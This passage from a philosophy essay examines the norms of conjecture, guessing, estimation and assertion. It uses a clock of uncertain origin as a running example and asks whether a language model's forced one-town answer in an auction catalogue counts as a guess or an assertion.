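She agrees that a speaker needs less evidence to conjecture something than to assert it. But she thinks conjecture is more demanding in another way, because the speaker must also know how good the evidence is. A child who sees that the clock has stopped can properly say so without any opinion about her evidence. Someone who conjectures that the mainspring has broken must know that the evidence favours this but doesn't settle it.

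One argument for the usual view is that a conjecture expresses less confidence than an assertion, and less confidence takes less evidence to justify, so a conjecture should too. Simion replies that a permissible attitude doesn't make the act that expresses it permissible. Someone may be entitled to dislike a neighbour but not to be rude to him. Conversely, a parent may properly scold a five-year-old for pulling the cat's tail, to teach him not to, while thinking him too young to blame.

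The other argument relies on Turri's ranking. Simion accepts the ranking, but she says it shows only how much evidence for a claim each act requires. It doesn't show what else the speaker needs, such as being able to tell what that evidence is.

### The argument from assertion

Simion's own account builds on a classification of speech acts that Kent Bach and Robert Harnish published in 1979. They sort acts by the attitudes a speaker expresses, and they put conjecturing in a group called suggestives, along with guessing, speculating and suggesting. Her argument runs as follows:

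1. To conjecture p is to express the belief that there is reason, but not sufficient reason, to believe p, and the intention that the hearer believe this too.
2. To assert something is to express the belief that it is so, and the intention that the hearer believe it too.
3. So to conjecture p is to assert something else, namely that there is reason, but not sufficient reason, to believe p.
4. One may assert only what one knows.
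5. So one may conjecture p only if one knows that there is reason, but not sufficient reason, to believe p.

The last step assumes that the rules for a general kind of act also apply to its specific forms. For example, if dancers must wear light shoes, people who waltz must wear them too, though waltzing may have further rules. Simion therefore claims only that this knowledge is necessary for a proper conjecture, not that it is sufficient.

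Simion then changes the conclusion in two ways. First, she makes the rule depend on the evidence the speaker has. Otherwise, a scientist could break it through no fault of her own, because a colleague elsewhere might have found conclusive evidence that morning. Second, she replaces "reason" with "warrant", meaning support that clearly favours p over its denial, so a probability barely above 50% isn't enough. Her final norm permits a conjecture only when speakers know that they have warrant for it and that this warrant is too weak for full belief.

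People who make a conjecture don't have to believe it or have any particular degree of confidence in it. Simion thinks that investigators may make conjectures during an inquiry while holding back from any opinion.

### Is a conjecture really an assertion?

Step 3 is the most disputed. Gaszczyk (2022), in *Norms of Constatives*, points out that Bach and Harnish treat assertion and conjecture as two of many kinds of statement. They say that someone who conjectures p doesn't express a belief that p. Simion can accept this, since on her reading the speaker expresses a belief about the evidence. But she goes beyond their classification when she concludes that conjectures are a kind of assertion.

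Gaszczyk also argues that conjectures fail the usual tests for assertion. Suppose some friends missed the Euro 2020 football final, and one of them says, "I conjecture that England won." It would be fair to ask "What makes you say that?", but someone who asked "How do you know?" would seem to have missed the word "conjecture". A defender of Simion can reply that we should instead test the claim that the speaker has some reason to think England won, and that "How do you know you have any reason to think so?" is a reasonable question. Gaszczyk grants that some of the tests then give the result Simion needs, but objects that they no longer test what the speaker seemed to be saying.

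Gaszczyk thinks that conjecturing differs from asserting even on Simion's reading, because an insincere conjecture isn't a lie. Liv, another of the friends, says "I conjecture that England won" with no reason to think so, because she wants the others to believe that she has one. Gaszczyk says that Liv misleads them but doesn't lie, since she can truthfully deny having claimed that England won. This shows that she hasn't lied about the match. But if Simion is right, Liv claimed to have some evidence and knew that she had none, which looks much more like a lie. People who accept Simion's account will probably call it one, so the case is unlikely to persuade them.

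False conjectures are a bigger problem for step 3. Suppose a historian has good but incomplete evidence that the clock was made in Augsburg, and conjectures that it was. Then a bill turns up from a maker in Nuremberg. On Simion's reading, the historian asserted only that there was some evidence for Augsburg and that it was insufficient, and both claims were true. Yet the conjecture was wrong, and the historian ought to withdraw it. Gaszczyk notes that Simion's account would call for a retraction if the speaker had lacked a reason for the conjecture, but not because the conjecture was false.

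By contrast, Kissine (2008) argues that people who conjecture or guess are still committed to the truth of what they say, even though these acts are weaker than flat assertions. This fits the historian better, because a conjecture about the clock seems to be a claim about the clock, made on limited evidence. Simion could accept this and still require speakers to know how good their evidence is, but she would need another argument for doing so.

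Step 4 is the knowledge norm of assertion, which Mandelkern and Dorst reject. If they are right that people may assert whatever they believe, steps 1 to 3 lead only to the weaker conclusion that speakers must believe they have some evidence but not enough. Conjecture would still involve a thought about one's own evidence, but it wouldn't require knowledge.

### What conjectures are for

Simion also offers an argument that doesn't depend on Bach and Harnish. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts kept animals alive by pumping it, and so hearts continued to exist. She thinks conjecture likewise has the function of letting hearers know that the speaker has some evidence but not enough, and that this explains why people keep conjecturing. Speakers normally pass on knowledge that they have themselves, so a conjecture works as it should when the speaker knows how strong the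 evidence is.

In *What is Good Thinking?*, McKenna questions Simion's parallel argument that the function of assertion is to give hearers knowledge by testimony. Someone who hears that the wandering albatross has the largest wingspan of any living bird may look it up, and then know it from the search rather than from the speaker. McKenna asks why Simion's account should count only cases where hearers take the speaker's word.

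The same doubt applies more strongly to conjecture, because people naturally respond to a conjecture by looking into it. If a colleague checks the guild records in Augsburg because of the historian's conjecture, the conjecture has been useful whether or not the historian knew how strong the evidence was. Simion herself says that the main function of conjecture is plausibly to make progress in inquiry, which seems right but supports a looser norm than hers.

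Her best evidence may be that some sentences sound strange. A doctor would sound strange if she conjectured that a patient had flu and then added that she couldn't think why anyone would believe it. A norm that required only having evidence, and not being aware of it, would not explain this, because people can have good evidence without being able to identify it.

The awareness need not be detailed, though. An antiques dealer may feel strongly that a clock is from Augsburg without being able to say what prompted the feeling. If the dealer knows that such feelings have been right seven times out of ten, the dealer knows there is some warrant for Augsburg and can fairly answer "What makes you say that?" with "My eye is usually good." A dealer with the same feeling but no idea of its track record couldn't give that answer, and on Simion's view should only guess.

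### Too much evidence

Simion's norm sets an upper limit on the evidence for a conjecture as well as a lower one. It would be odd for a doctor to conjecture that a patient has flu while claiming to have conclusive evidence, since she could simply say that he has it. On Simion's account, a curator who holds the maker's bill may not conjecture that the clock comes from Augsburg. Turri's ranking sets only minimum standards.

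The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that speakers should be as informative as they can. This general rule of conversation might explain the oddity without a special norm, because the doctor who only conjectures is holding something back. Simion replies that this is no reason to leave the limit out of the norm for conjecture, because holding back information gives hearers a false belief about what the speaker knows.

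In support, she points out that people who are certain there is a table in front of them can say so without guaranteeing it, and nobody complains about the missing guarantee. But someone who conjectures what they know invites the complaint "Why didn't you tell me you knew?" It makes little difference to the curator whether the fault is breaking Grice's rule or breaking a norm of conjecture, because the bidder is misled in the same way.

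### The likeliest of several answers

The lower limit matters more for the clock, since Augsburg has a probability of only 38%. Simion asks whether a speaker may conjecture the most likely of, say, ten incompatible options when its probability is below 50%. She returns to the problem later with a detective who has seven suspects. On the evidence, the butler has a 40% chance of being guilty and each of the victim's six sons has a 10% chance. Surely the detective may conjecture that the butler did it.

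Simion agrees, but says that the permission is practical. The detective has a contract to find the murderer and must pursue somebody, so she can't suspend judgement. The evidence alone doesn't justify the conjecture, because it makes the butler's innocence more likely than his guilt. Simion compares the case to a coin with a 40% chance of landing heads. If any conjecture about that coin is permitted, it is that the coin won't land heads.

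The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because the only alternative to heads is tails, which is more likely at 60%. The detective has seven suspects, and the butler is four times as likely as any other. A closer comparison would be a loaded seven-sided die that lands on one 40% of the time and on each other number 10% of the time. Most people would say "one" if asked which number will come up, and many would be willing to call this a conjecture.

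Simion could answer that conjectures, unlike guesses, don't depend on the question. To conjecture something is to indicate that the evidence supports it, and evidence that leaves a claim more likely false than true doesn't support believing it. This would be a principled difference between guessing and conjecturing. It also produces very different verdicts about the clock, if we assume that the speaker knows how well the evidence supports each percentage:

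| Answer | Probability | Good guess? | Permissible conjecture on Simion's norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augsburg | 38% | yes | no |
| Augsburg or Nuremberg | 68% | yes | yes |
| Augsburg, Nuremberg or Strasbourg | 88% | yes | yes |
| One of the four towns | 100% | yes | no, because the speaker knows it |
| Not Augsburg | 62% | no | yes, if 62% is clearly enough above half |

So "Augsburg" is a good guess but not a permissible conjecture. If a collector had to hire a specialist that afternoon, Simion could accept the conjecture as practically permissible, like the detective's, as she does even for one made at gunpoint. It would still be defective as a report of the evidence.

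The verdict on "Augsburg" depends on the lower limit, which Bach and Harnish don't set. Their definition requires only "reason, but not sufficient reason", and something can be improbable even when there is a reason to believe it. If the four towns began at 25% each and the style of the case raised Augsburg to 38%, the style is some reason to believe that the clock is from Augsburg, though plainly not enough. On the ordinary meaning of the words, "Augsburg" then satisfies their definition.

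Dropping the limit has a drawback, however. If the same evidence raised Nuremberg from 25% to 30%, there would be some reason to believe "Nuremberg" too, and a speaker could conjecture either town. That may be acceptable in research, where people often pursue rival conjectures, but a bidder who reads "We conjecture Nuremberg" will assume that no other town is more likely. An intermediate norm would let a speaker conjecture the best-supported answer, even below 50%, if there is real evidence for it. It would permit "the butler" and "Augsburg" but not "Nuremberg".

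Keeping the limit also creates a problem. As with guessing about each town separately, Simion's norm as stated seems to permit all four denials, from "not Augsburg" to "not Prague", although they can't all be true. Gaszczyk mentions an argument that could block this, citing an earlier book by Simion. The argument is that if we could conjecture that one lottery ticket lost, we could conjecture the same of every ticket, but we may not conjecture that they all lost, so we may not conjecture it of even one. Applied to the clock, though, that argument would rule out even "not Prague", which is 88% likely to be true.

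### Supposing and putting up a hypothesis

People also say things about the clock that require no evidence. A historian might begin, "Suppose it comes from Prague," and then work out what marks a Prague maker would have left. According to Bach and Harnish, someone who supposes something expresses only the belief that its consequences are worth considering. The historian may think Prague very unlikely and suppose it only to show that it leads to a contradiction. Gaszczyk says that a listener who demands a justification has misunderstood what the speaker is doing.

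In Simion's view, proposing a hypothesis is similar, because it too invites people to see what follows. How much support a hypothesis needs depends on the downsides of investigating it and what the investigation might reveal. If someone can check for a Prague maker's mark in a minute with a torch, it makes sense to start with Prague, even at 12%. If the only test for Augsburg would destroy the case, the owner might reasonably want to be almost sure before agreeing to it.

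Someone who conjectures, by contrast, implies that they already have some evidence. In Simion's example, a colleague asks what she will be teaching next year and she answers, "I conjecture that I will teach epistemology." If she had no reason to think so, the colleague could properly criticise her for conjecturing it, but not for supposing it in order to plan her week.

Writers don't always distinguish conjecturing from hypothesising. Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, used "conjecture" for bold ideas that scientists put forward to try to refute, and Bach and Harnish list hypothesising both with conjecturing and with supposing. Simion says that if the two words turn out to name a single act, her account is a proposal for improving the language. It would be useful to have separate words for "this is worth testing" and "I have some evidence for this".

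### Three estimates from the same probabilities

Guesses and conjectures about the clock's origin are either right or wrong, but an answer about a quantity can also be nearly right. Suppose a clockmaker must say, before opening the clock, how many of its wheels need replacing. There is a 40% chance that none do, a 30% chance that one does, a 20% chance that two do, and a 10% chance that damp has ruined a set of six.

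If only the exact number counts, the best answer is 0, the most probable value (the mode). It is also the best single-number guess under filtering, though it has a 60% chance of being wrong.

If an answer is worse the further it is from the truth, the best answer depends on how we measure the error. One measure is the distance itself, so that a miss of four wheels is four times as bad as a miss of one. Another squares the distance, so that it is sixteen times as bad. To find the expected error, we multiply the error in each case by the probability of that case and add the results. For an answer of 1, the expected distance is

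0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.1

The three measures favour three different answers:

| Answer | Chance of not being exactly right | Expected distance | Expected squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the mode) | **60%** | 1.30 | 4.70 |
| 1 (the median) | 70% | **1.10** | 3.10 |
| 1.3 (the mean) | 100% | 1.22 | **3.01** |
| 2 | 80% | 1.50 | 3.50 |

The answer that minimizes expected distance is the median, the value with no more than half the probability on either side of it. If the clockmaker moves the answer up slightly from 0, it has a 60% chance of getting closer to the truth and a 40% chance of getting further away. The expected distance therefore keeps falling until the answer reaches 1. Above 1, there is a 70% chance that the true value is lower, so each further step increases the expected distance.

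Expected squared distance selects the mean, which is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.3. For any answer a, the expected squared distance equals

3.01 + (a − 1.3)²

This is smallest when a is 1.3. The 3.01 that remains comes from the clockmaker's uncertainty, and no choice of answer can remove it.

The mean is also much more sensitive to unlikely extremes. If the damp would have ruined 20 wheels instead of six, the mean would rise from 1.3 to 2.7, while the mode would stay at 0 and the median at 1.

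The best answer depends on its purpose. Suppose the clockmaker has to order the new wheels in advance, and each missing wheel costs four times as much as each spare one. The best order is then two wheels, with an expected cost of 2.7 times that of a spare wheel, compared with 3.2 for ordering one or three.

This also explains the earlier case of the clock's date. The 1590s were the most likely decade, but the 1650s were the most likely to be within a decade of the right one. The median is in the 1640s and the mean is in the 1630s, which have no chance of being right. A person who names the 1650s has broken the rules for guessing only if they were trying to name the exact decade.

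### An estimate that cannot be true

The number of wheels replaced must be whole, so if the clockmaker says "1.3" and a customer takes it as an exact count, the customer hears a claim that the clockmaker knows is false. That claim would violate every norm of assertion that requires truth, belief or knowledge, including Mandelkern and Dorst's weak one. It isn't a permissible guess either, because 1.3 isn't a possible answer.

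Yet the clockmaker may be sincere. Although 0 is the most likely number of wheels to replace in each clock, a workshop that took in 100 clocks with the same probabilities could expect to replace about 130 wheels, and it would be foolish to budget for none. The estimate is good because it can be expected to come close, even though it can't be exactly right.

The Italian probability theorist Bruno de Finetti marked this difference with the words "prediction" and "prevision". A prediction is an attempt to pick out which possible outcome will happen, so it is a kind of guess. A prevision is a person's expected value for a quantity, which need not be a value the quantity could take. One way he proposed to find out someone's prevision was to have them name a figure and penalize them in proportion to the square of its distance from the truth. As the formula for the wheels shows, a person who wants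 the lowest expected penalty will name the mean.

The philosophers Richard Jeffrey and James Joyce applied the same idea to credences. If we count a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, a credence of 0.38 in "The clock comes from Augsburg" is an estimate of the claim's value. It can't be exactly right, because the claim is either true or false, but it has the lowest expected squared error, at about 0.24, compared with 0.38 for an estimate of 0 and 0.62 for an estimate of 1. Plain distance would instead favour an estimate of 0 for this claim and every other claim with a probability below one half. An account of accurate credences therefore can't use just any measure of distance.

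The clockmaker's estimate of 1.3 is about the wheels, just as the historian's conjecture is about the clock. Reading the estimate as short for the assertion "The expected number is 1.3," which the clockmaker can know to be true, faces the same difficulty as Simion's reading of conjecture. If the clock turns out to need six new wheels, that assertion was still true, but the estimate was off by 4.7.

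### Four acts compared

Bach and Harnish group guesses with conjectures. Simion stays neutral on this grouping because small children can guess but are probably too young to have beliefs about the strength of their evidence. The example of small children supports treating guesses and conjectures separately.

Speakers can also move from one act to another during a conversation. A cataloguer who has asserted "Augsburg" and can't answer "How do you know?" may say, "All right, it's only a conjecture." *Norms of Speech Acts*, following the philosopher Laura Caponetto, calls this amending a speech act. The cataloguer hasn't withdrawn the claim altogether, but is less strongly committed to it and must be ready for a different question.

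The requirements for conjecture and assertion in this table are the disputed ones that Simion and the defenders of the knowledge norm propose:

| Act | What it requires | What counts as failure | Fair challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | no evidence, though a good guess doesn't pass over a likelier answer of the same kind | the answer is false | "Isn't another answer likelier?" |
| Conjecture | knowing that one has some evidence for the claim, but not enough | the claim is false, or the speaker had no evidence for it | "What makes you say that?" |
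| Estimate | a view of how likely the possible values are, and a measure of error that suits the purpose | the figure is too far from the true value for that purpose | "How far off could it be?" |
| Assertion | knowledge | the claim is false, or the speaker didn't know it | "How do you know?" |

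## Whether a model's forced answer is a guess

When a model enters "Augsburg" in the auction house's "place of origin" field, the software gives it no way to leave the field blank or to name two towns. This alone may seem to make the entry a guess. The argument runs as follows:

1. The software accepts exactly one town, so the model can't decline or give a partial answer such as "Augsburg or Nuremberg".
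2. The model must therefore name a town whatever its evidence.
3. A speaker who must answer whatever their evidence doesn't present themselves as knowing the answer.
4. To assert something is to present oneself as knowing it.
5. So the entry is not an assertion. It still answers the question, and an answer that makes no claim to knowledge is a guess.

The third step depends on the speaker being free not to answer. If a curator who could have said nothing says "Augsburg", we infer that the curator has some evidence for it. We can't infer this if the curator had to name a town.

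But suppose two students take a multiple-choice test about the clock, with no option for "I don't know". One has read the maker's bill, the other has no idea, and both tick "Augsburg". Only the student with no idea has guessed, although the format is the same for both. The student who read the bill could truthfully say afterwards that they knew the answer and didn't guess. The argument therefore fails at its last step, because a person can know an answer without presenting themselves as knowing it.

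A defender could say that both students guessed in Horowitz's broad sense, where a guesser may be certain. But then a bidder would learn nothing about how far to trust the model's entry from hearing it called a guess. Gaszczyk proposes treating exam questions as a separate speech act, which suggests a different reply, that a tick is an exam answer and neither a guess nor an assertion. That seems reasonable for a test that a teacher will mark, but less so for a catalogue, because nobody has an answer key for it.

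The argument does show that a forced answer by itself gives us no reason to think the speaker is claiming to know. To tell whether it is a guess, we need to know more about the speaker.

### Answers under pressure

Dorst and Mandelkern imagine threatening to punch someone who fails to guess the exact number of jellybeans in a jar. That person should name a number, such as 457, even if they have very little idea of the answer. If the threat is instead to punch them for a wrong answer, they should keep quiet, even if they do have an idea. In both cases, what the person says may not match the answer they have in mind. Someone who says "457" may think only that there are a few hundred.

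The catalogue field can have the same effect. Suppose a human cataloguer has the model's percentages and a J of 5. Their best guess is "Augsburg or Nuremberg", but the software will accept only "Augsburg". If they enter that, they have made a guess as a speech act, but it isn't their mental guess. So a model's answer might also be a guess as a speech act, even if the model has no mental guesses.

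Pressure doesn't always turn an answer into a guess. In Simion's example of a conjecture made at gunpoint, the threat excuses the speaker, but they have still made a conjecture, and a defective one if they have no evidence. Assertions seem to work the same way. If a kidnapper forces a curator to phone a bidder and say "The clock comes from Augsburg", the curator has still asserted it, even if we don't blame them for it.

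The jellybean guesser and the curator are both under threat, but only the guesser is told to guess. The curator is told to say something that a listener will take as a claim to know. A user who tells a model to "just pick one" is asking for a guess. A field labelled "place of origin" is closer to the curator's case, because it is meant to hold a fact about the clock and its contents go to bidders.

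Ernest Sosa's *Judgment and Agency* (2015) describes a patient at an eye examination who reads rows of shrinking letters aloud, a case Carter quotes at length in *Sosa on Knowledge, Judgment and Guessing*. Eventually the patient can't tell whether a letter is an E or an F, but he carries on, though nobody is threatening him, until the technician stops him. Without knowing it, he reads that row correctly year after year. Sosa says that the patient is "in effect" guessing, because he doesn't recognise his eyesight as reliable enough at that size. But the patient's answers aren't right by luck, so Sosa also credits him with a low grade of knowledge that doesn't require belief.

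Carter agrees that the patient is guessing but denies that he knows. He compares the patient with a worker who can reliably tell the sex of chicks but can't explain how. The worker can know that her verdicts are right if she believes them, but if she thinks she is guessing, Carter thinks this gives her reason to doubt her own reliability, and so she doesn't know. The patient could overcome this problem by learning his record from the eye specialist, since he would then no longer think he was guessing.

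On both views, a guess can come from a very reliable source, so a model could be right about every clock and still be guessing. The patient is guessing because of how he regards his own ability, and it is hard to say what the equivalent would be in a model. Asking the model how likely its answer is to be right may not settle the question because, as Wagner and Abend concede, current models often state probabilities badly, and a report given afterwards may not reflect whatever produced the answer.

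### What "Augsburg" leaves out

Suppose the auction house has a second clock with a clear maker's mark, and the model gives Augsburg a probability of 97% and each of the other three towns 1%. The model enters "Augsburg" in the field for both clocks, though the chance of error is 62% for the first and 3% for the second. If the model always names the most likely of the four towns, a reader can infer only that Augsburg had a probability of at least 25%.

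If a catalogue lists 100 clocks of each kind, about 135 of the 200 entries (67.5%) will be right. A bidder who applies this average to every entry will trust the entries for the first kind far too much and those for the second kind too little.

If the model could choose how many towns to name, its answers would often reveal the difference. On Dorst and Mandelkern's formula, "Augsburg" is the best guess about the first clock only when J is above 10.25. For the second clock, it is the best guess once

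0.97 × J^(3/4) > 0.98 × J^(1/2), so J^(1/4) > 0.98/0.97 = 1.0103, so J > 1.04.

Almost anyone who cares at all about being informative would therefore name only Augsburg for the second clock, even if the software accepted longer answers. So the field mainly changes what people say about the first clock.

Even knowing the hidden percentage wouldn't settle whether an answer is a guess. Someone who reads a town's mark on a clock's case may know where the clock was made. Someone who has heard only that 97 out of 100 similar clocks come from Augsburg is more like the holder of a lottery ticket, who on many accounts of knowledge doesn't know that the ticket will lose.

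### When someone else reads the answer

Suppose a user tells the model to pick one town, and it answers, "The clock comes from Augsburg." The user then copies that sentence into a letter to a buyer who never saw the instruction. Has a guess become an assertion?

Bach and Harnish hold that the act depends on what the speaker expresses. If they are right, the buyer's reading can't change what the model did, and a buyer who takes a guess for a claim to know has misunderstood the answer. Simion dislikes how heavily their classification relies on speakers' intentions. That reliance is especially awkward when the speaker is a language model, which may have no intentions.

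We could instead let the audience decide whether a sentence is a guess or an assertion, so that the same sentence is a guess for the user and an assertion for the buyer. This reflects the buyer's risk, but it would also make a joke an assertion for anyone who didn't get it.

The setting is a better guide to whether an answer is a guess. In an eye clinic, everyone understands that the patient will reach letters he can't make out, so he misleads nobody by saying "E" without hedging. In a catalogue, readers expect the auction house to vouch for each entry. "Augsburg" is harder to classify because it appears in two settings, the data-entry screen and the printed page.

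Repeating a model's answer is a separate act from giving it. The user who writes to the buyer makes a new claim, which is improper under the knowledge norm. If the model's answer was a guess, it remains a guess after the user repeats it. The auction house also performs a new act when it prints the entry.

This is harder to apply when software sends the entry to the bidder and no person repeats it. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne 2024) discusses a comparable case from Green and Michel, in which a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses whatever the system produces. An auction house that publishes every entry its software returns similarly endorses them all. The printed "Augsburg" could then be the house's assertion, even if the model was guessing or performed no speech act.

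### Can a model assert or guess?

Williams and Bayne give three reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions. First, people keep using chatbots because they are informative often enough, so being informative is arguably part of a chatbot's function. Second, chatbots appear to do different things with sentences, such as asking, pretending and stating facts, and we worry about falsehoods mainly when a chatbot appears to be stating facts. Third, chatbots can defend and explain what they have said, and withdraw it when someone shows that it is wrong.

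They also think the objections are weighty. A chatbot may not understand its words, and it may lack beliefs and intentions, like ants that happen to spell out a sentence in the sand. Some theories, such as Grice's, require a speaker to intend that the hearer recognise the speaker's intention, which takes an ability to reason about other minds.

The remaining objection concerns norms. Butlin and Viebahn argue in *AI assertion* that an asserter's output must have the function of describing things, and that others must be able to sanction the asserter. They think models trained only to predict text fail the first requirement. Williams and Bayne explain that being open to sanction requires three things: others keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn allow that some chatbots may meet the first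 two conditions, but argue that losing credibility isn't bad for current chatbots. They compare these chatbots to a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough people press a complaint button. The thermometer responds to criticism but has no interests that the criticism could harm.

One compromise is that somebody else asserts things through the chatbot, as a father might send his eight-year-old daughter to a shop to speak for him. Williams and Bayne reply that in most chatbot conversations there is no obvious person in the father's position. Another compromise is that users only make believe that a chatbot is speaking. Williams and Bayne object that this puts chatbots in the same category as calculators.

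Williams and Bayne themselves think chatbots are proto-asserters, which have only some of an asserter's abilities, or have them only in part. They compare them to a toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "Zoo!" The toddler may have a shaky grasp of the word and little idea of what listeners know, but is plainly on the way to making assertions. As evidence that models have something like beliefs, Williams and Bayne cite Marks and Tegmark, who found that patterns of internal activity in two models tracked whether statements were true. When Marks and Tegmark altered that activity, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false.

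Later work has not settled whether a forced answer is a guess. *The Polite Liar* (2025) holds that when a model says "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar, it is making an assertion and so claiming to know. By that standard, "Augsburg" at 38% looks like a defective assertion. But nobody told the model in the meeting example to pick a time, and a user who has just said "pick one" has much less reason to take the answer as a claim to know.

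*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) focuses more on hearers. It considers the suggestion that if an employee's announcement over an airport loudspeaker counts as an assertion, the same announcement by a computer should too. Even if the computer's announcement is only a "quasi-assertion", passengers may learn from it in the same way. The beliefs and intentions behind an ordinary assertion may make no difference to how hearers get knowledge from it.

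Sambrotta (2026), by contrast, argues in *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* that models only simulate assertions, because they reproduce statistical patterns without taking part in practices of commitment. He proposes calling the results "degenerate speech acts". Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, thinks responsibility for what a chatbot says appears to belong to the chatbot itself, so either chatbots don't really speak or we need a broader notion of responsibility.

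These arguments are about assertion, and guessing may be easier. Simion notes that even small children seem able to guess. The toddler whose "Zoo!" is only a proto-assertion can still properly guess which hand hides a sweet. On Benton and Turri's ranking, a guess needs no evidence and earns no credit, so it matters less that a chatbot has no reputation it cares about losing.

A guesser must still be trying to answer correctly, as Sosa's patient tries to get the letters right. Developers train models to choose correct answers, which gives a model's output something like that aim. Whether this is enough depends on whether guessing requires an intention. If it does, and models have no intentions, then "Augsburg" is not a guess, just as the ants' sentence is not.

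The three possible verdicts therefore suit different cases. "Guess" fits best when a user tells a chatbot to pick an answer and the chatbot can explain its choice, compare the alternatives, and change its answer when the user points out a mistake. "No speech act" is most convincing when a program reads the model's probabilities for four town names and stores the most probable one. Like a thermometer reading, the result can be useful evidence even though nobody has said anything.

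If models can assert at all, it is natural to call their unprompted statements assertions. On Mandelkern and Dorst's view, guessing and asserting are the same act, so forced answers may be assertions too.

### Moore's paradox as a test

In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell apart the speech acts other people perform. They used Moorean sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that," which sound wrong as assertions but are fine if the speaker is only reading the first half aloud.

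The researchers tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven models with publicly available weights from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families. Each model answered both with and without writing out its reasoning first. The researchers built sentences from 200 simple claims, attributed them to a speaker called Robin, and asked the models whether what she said made sense. For comparison, they used an ordinary sentence ending "but that's okay" and a contradiction ending "but it isn't".

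Overall, the models accepted the ordinary sentences most often, the Moorean ones less often and the contradictions least often, as people do. Rewording the Moorean sentences generally didn't make the models accept them more often, so the models weren't just recognising a familiar string of words.

The researchers then put Robin in a classroom, where a teacher had asked her to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment. If the models were sensitive to the speech act, this should help only the sentence whose first half she was reading. Acceptance changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

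| What Robin says in the classroom | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The worksheet sentence, "but I don't believe that" | +53 | +40 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | −4 | +10 |
| An ordinary sentence | +6 | +15 |

This is good evidence that most of the models distinguish asserting a sentence from reading it aloud, but weaker evidence that they work out what a speaker must believe.

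To check this, the researchers described twelve situations and asked each model what Robin would say in each. Separately, they gave each model a sentence and asked which situations she might be in when she said it. In one situation, an inspection has shown that a high glass walkway is safe, but Robin can't bring herself to believe it. Nearly all the models predicted that she might say it wasn't safe, which matches her belief rather than her evidence. All but one of the Qwen, Gemma and Haiku models ruled out her saying "It's safe, but I don't believe that." Yet when given that sentence, most of those models answered that she might be in this situation.

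Such mismatches became more common when the models reasoned first. They occurred in 27 to 58% of the situations, depending on the model family, in which a model had said that Robin wouldn't use the Moorean sentence. Without context, 70% of the reasoning texts the researchers examined rejected the sentence by citing a rule, such as Moore's paradox itself or the principle that sincere assertion implies belief. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox "as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers". They caution that reasoning texts may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, and that larger commercial models may behave differently.

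The study doesn't test guessing, but its mathematics shows what such a test would need. Robin's chance of saying a sentence u in a situation s is proportional to

A(s, u) ÷ (the number of situations in which u is literally true)

The first term, A, is 1 if the norm of Robin's act permits the sentence and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by the number of situations in which the sentence is true favours more informative sentences. In a simplified version with four situations, "The gate is closed" is true in three and the Moorean sentence in two. When Robin is reading aloud, the norm permits both, even if the gate is open. Their weights are 1/3 and 1/2, so she says them with probabilities of 40% and 60%.

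Zheng and colleagues note in an appendix that guessing and promising commit a speaker differently than reading does, so each would need its own norm and its own values of A. The constraint of filtering could provide these for a guess. If Robin had the percentages 38, 30, 20 and 12, A would be 1 for "Augsburg" and 0 for "Prague", wherever the clock was from. Under the knowledge norm of assertion, A would be 0 for both.

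A new experiment could put Robin on a quiz show where the host insists on an answer, and test whether the models accept "The clock comes from Augsburg, but I don't believe that". Mandelkern and Dorst's view implies that they shouldn't, because a guesser can't immediately add an admission of doubt, though someone reading from a worksheet can. If the models accepted it as readily as the worksheet sentence, they would be treating guessing like reading aloud. But the experiment would only show how a model judges Robin's speech, not what the model itself is doing when it answers "Augsburg".

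### Do forced answers follow a ranking?

A good guess about the clock has to reflect how likely each town is. A tester can check this by listing the four towns in all 24 possible orders. A model that follows its ranking will choose Augsburg every time, while one that always takes the first option will choose each town six times. The tester can also change the wording or add an option that should make no difference.

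Even an unpopular option can affect how a model divides probability among the other options. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives an example from a survey question about the importance of family. With "not at all important" on the list, a model might give 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". Without that option, the figures might become 75% and 15%, even though it had received very little probability. "Very important" would then go from 12 times as likely as "not very important" to 5 times as likely, which violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that Skipper wants guesses to follow.

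A forced answer would be "very important" in both cases, so unstable probabilities don't always produce unstable answers. But the top answer's lead is much narrower for the clock, where Augsburg is only about 1.3 times as likely as Nuremberg. A similar shift could put Nuremberg first.

*Second Guess* (2026) uses such changes to detect uncertainty. The model gets a question with four options, then the same question with "I don't know" inserted at a random position. If the model gives the same answer both times, that answer is kept. Any change counts as "I don't know", even a change to another of the original options. This makes sense for the clock, because a model that switches from Augsburg to Nuremberg after seeing "I don't know" has received no new evidence about either town.

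A model that chooses "Unknown" isn't always unsure of the answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that when "Unknown" was added as an option to true-or-false questions, three models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with random unrelated words had a similar effect, even though those words don't express doubt, so the drop alone doesn't show that many of the earlier correct answers were guesses. On multiple-choice questions, adding "Unknown" made little difference.

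The wording of the last option can matter too. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) tested GPT-3.5, now a very old model, on questions whose last option was always correct. With five options, the model chose the last one 17% of the time when it was worded "Something else" and 32% when it was worded "None of the above". With eleven options, the figures were 11% and 12%. *SATA-BENCH* (2025) reports that some small models tend to choose a wrong option over "I don't know", although it measured only modest differences between "I don't know" and "None of the above".

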